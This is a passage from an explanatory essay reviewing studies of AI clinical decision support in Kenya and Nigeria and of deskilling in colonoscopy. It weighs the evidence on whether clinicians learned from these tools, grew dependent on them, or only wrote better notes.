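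Penda's staff set the boundaries between the colours with definitions and sample cases, not numerical thresholds. They wrote these into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each record. They wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, and acting on all of these would have changed the officers' note-taking too drastically, so the staff made the criteria for those alerts more lenient. Once AI Consult was in use, they stopped alerts about tests the clinics didn't offer and about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

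In the first two weeks, officers gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated, and this later fell to between 4% and 7%. They rated only one response in eight, so the measure is rough, but the drop suggests that clinicians' feedback can improve a system quickly when developers can act on it by editing a page of text.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about AI Consult, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits chosen at random. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the AI group:

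| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided, following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11 |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 14 |

At first, officers often ignored the red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where AI Consult ran without showing its alerts. In March, Penda began coaching officers individually and telling them how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked among their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The later results therefore reflect both AI Consult and Penda's efforts to get officers to respond to it.

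The doctors on the panel saw only the records, so they could not tell whether an officer had treated a patient better or just described the treatment better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for Penda.

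### Did the officers learn?

Korom and colleagues also measured the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response on any part of the record was red. Over the study, this share fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Because the comparison group saw no similar fall, it is unlikely that patients became easier to treat or that the revised prompt produced fewer red alerts for everyone. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared.

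However, the alerts depend on what officers write. An officer who had always asked about vomiting but never recorded the answer could avoid a red alert by writing it down. Officers also had a reason to write notes that avoided alerts, since a pop-up interrupted their work and Penda ranked them on the alerts they left unresolved. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They give it as a possible reason why GPT-4.1 found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while doctors rating the same kind of records found 12.7%.

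Longer notes alone don't explain the fall in red alerts. The typical note in the AI group grew from about 500 to 600 characters, but the comparison group's notes grew almost as much, from 400 to 490, and its red alerts didn't fall. Officers with AI Consult may have learned which details it checked for. They may also have learned to complete a section before leaving it, because leaving it triggered the check.

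First alerts about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which looks more like better care than better note-taking. But AI Consult had already commented on the history and diagnosis by the time an officer entered a treatment, so the improvement could reflect help earlier in the same visit. Korom and colleagues respond that alerts about the history, which comes first, also fell. However, the history is where better care is hardest to distinguish from better note-taking.

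Doctors found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis, compared with 20.5% of those that ended with a green one. For tests, the colour made no difference to the error rate. The officers probably learned to make some better decisions, but we can't tell how much of the ten-point fall this explains. We also don't know what they would have done without AI Consult, because nobody switched it off. Anything they learned was probably established medicine that GPT-4o reminded them of, unlike the clue about sun-damaged skin, which came from studying a network's findings.

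### The randomized trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a larger set of Penda's clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time the clinicians had no extra incentives to follow the advice. Treatment failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, for instance from a missed diagnosis. Family doctors who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

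Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult only after this adjustment, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw officers with AI Consult and 401 saw officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

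Across 2,000 records, decisions were rated clearly better with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But the trial found no clear difference in several actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure, and some of these comparisons involved few patients. The software let officers copy suggestions into their notes, which could improve a record more than the care it describes.

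The doctors rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of the alerts and ignored 23%. The doctors thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in just 28% of cases.

The trial's report includes no analysis of whether officers learned from AI Consult, though the trial may have allowed a good test. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it, they would have treated their patients better than other control officers did, which would have reduced the difference between the trial's two groups. Comparing these former users with the other control officers would have shown whether any skill had lasted.

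### Checking plans against patients in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed the problem of judging care from notes. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's feedback and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient before comparing the two plans. The physician was meant to compare them without knowing which was which, but because of a software error, the comparison was properly blinded only for the last 491 patients. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

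The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Missing medications became slightly less common, falling by 2.5 points from 38.3%, but the workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

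The results for laboratory testing were no more encouraging. The feedback led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. The feedback hardly changed how many patients would have received the right treatment for these three conditions.

Academic physicians, who read the notes without seeing the patients, saw a much larger improvement. They reviewed plans for 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physicians had rated a plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change between plans. The academics found errors 15.8 points less often in the revised plans, while the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients improved by only 3.6 points, which could again be due to chance. Many of the disagreements concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have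 understood its long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have known that more aggressive treatment wouldn't work for a particular patient.

This weakens the evidence from Kenya, where the clearest improvements also appeared in doctors' reviews of records. It doesn't refute that evidence, because the Nigerian workers had different training, used a different prompt and were not treating the patients.

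The workers were also poor at choosing which advice to follow. About 53% of all the model's suggestions would have brought a plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the suggestions they accepted. The workers could have learned the model's mistakes too. Abaluck and colleagues don't report whether workers learned anything, but each worker wrote an unaided plan for every patient, so the researchers could check by comparing her first plans with her last. With about 30 patients per worker, they could detect only a large change.

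### Colonoscopy without the AI

Clinicians who come to depend on an AI system may get worse at working without it, a loss of skill called deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for it at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. The centres then used the program on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the days without it with those from the three months before it was introduced. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

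The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

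Omer Ahmad of University College London said the findings "temper the current enthusiasm for rapid adoption", according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, performing 1,382 examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Endoscopists may have been more hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all patients. The centre with the highest original rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually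 high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same centres had achieved before they had the program. In a randomized trial, this program had raised detection by about a fifth, and the same increase at these centres would have produced a rate of around 34%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in them become worse at working without it. A simpler possibility is that a change in patients or workload lowered detection both with and without AI.

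*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on deskilling and treats this one as an early signal. Later work is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar program. The table gives the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

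| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with AI but did not clearly keep the gain. Their detection rate appears higher after the AI phase than before it, but three of the seven clinicians did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for who performed each examination (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The group also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill or been mistaken for learning from AI.

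For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The studies also measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian figures would not show a decline in finding tiny adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any deskilling might be a temporary lapse in attention that fades once endoscopists stop using AI.

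Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal". However, endoscopists could have improved over the three years through practice alone.

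### How clinicians handle advice they can't explain

These studies count decisions but provide little evidence of how clinicians reach them. In *Redefining intelligence*, van Voorst (2025) studied this process as an anthropologist, interviewing and observing staff at hospitals in the Netherlands and Estonia.

Dutch dermatologists used a program that scored photographs of moles for cancer risk. They knew it seldom missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. When one photograph got a high score, a dermatologist zoomed in on it and decided to see the patient before doing anything else. He couldn't say what had made him doubt the program, and none of the doctors could explain how they recognized a result they shouldn't follow. "You just know," one said. Van Voorst calls this way of working "collaborative tinkering", in which doctor and program adjust to each other case by case.

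At an Estonian laboratory, a program searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. Staff described themselves as its overseers, but van Voorst never saw anyone question a result. "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" the head of department said. Staff treated its outputs as facts on which to base new research. They also seemed unaware that a pharmaceutical company had funded the program's development and influenced which diseases it looked for.

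Neither the dermatologists nor the laboratory staff could explain their program's outputs, but only the dermatologists could learn much about its reliability from experience. A dermatologist can look at the mole herself and may later see a biopsy result, so she has some chance of learning when her doubts are justified. The laboratory staff were using a program to do work that no person had done before, so they had no judgement of their own to compare with its results.

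Van Voorst did not measure whether the dermatologists' doubts were correct. Their confidence is not evidence that they were, since the Nigerian health workers were also confident and were little better than chance at selecting advice. Van Voorst also writes that doctors' feedback improves the program as they use it, but gives no measurements of this. Most medical models stay fixed between updates, so the doctors may have been the only ones adjusting.

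### Testing for lasting skill

Random assignment is the best way to show that a tool caused a difference, but both Kenyan studies measured officers while AI Consult was available to them, so they don't show how the officers would perform without it. The colonoscopy studies measured unaided work but had no comparison group that worked over the same months without ever using AI. Ethnography can't measure skill, but it can suggest where to look for a loss of it. Such a loss would be more of a worry in the Estonian laboratory, where nobody checked the output, than in the Dutch clinic.

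A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a system for several months, then withdraw it from everyone. Researchers would compare the two groups' unaided decisions on verified cases right after the withdrawal and again some months later. For colonoscopy, such a trial would need roughly 820 unaided examinations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 per group to detect a fall half as large. The trial would need more examinations than this because results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar.

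Penda could run a version of this test with its existing software, because AI Consult can run without showing its alerts. Penda could hide the alerts from a random half of its experienced users and compare those users' patients with the patients of officers who had never used AI Consult. A physician would also have to examine some of the patients, as in Nigeria, because notes can improve without care improving.
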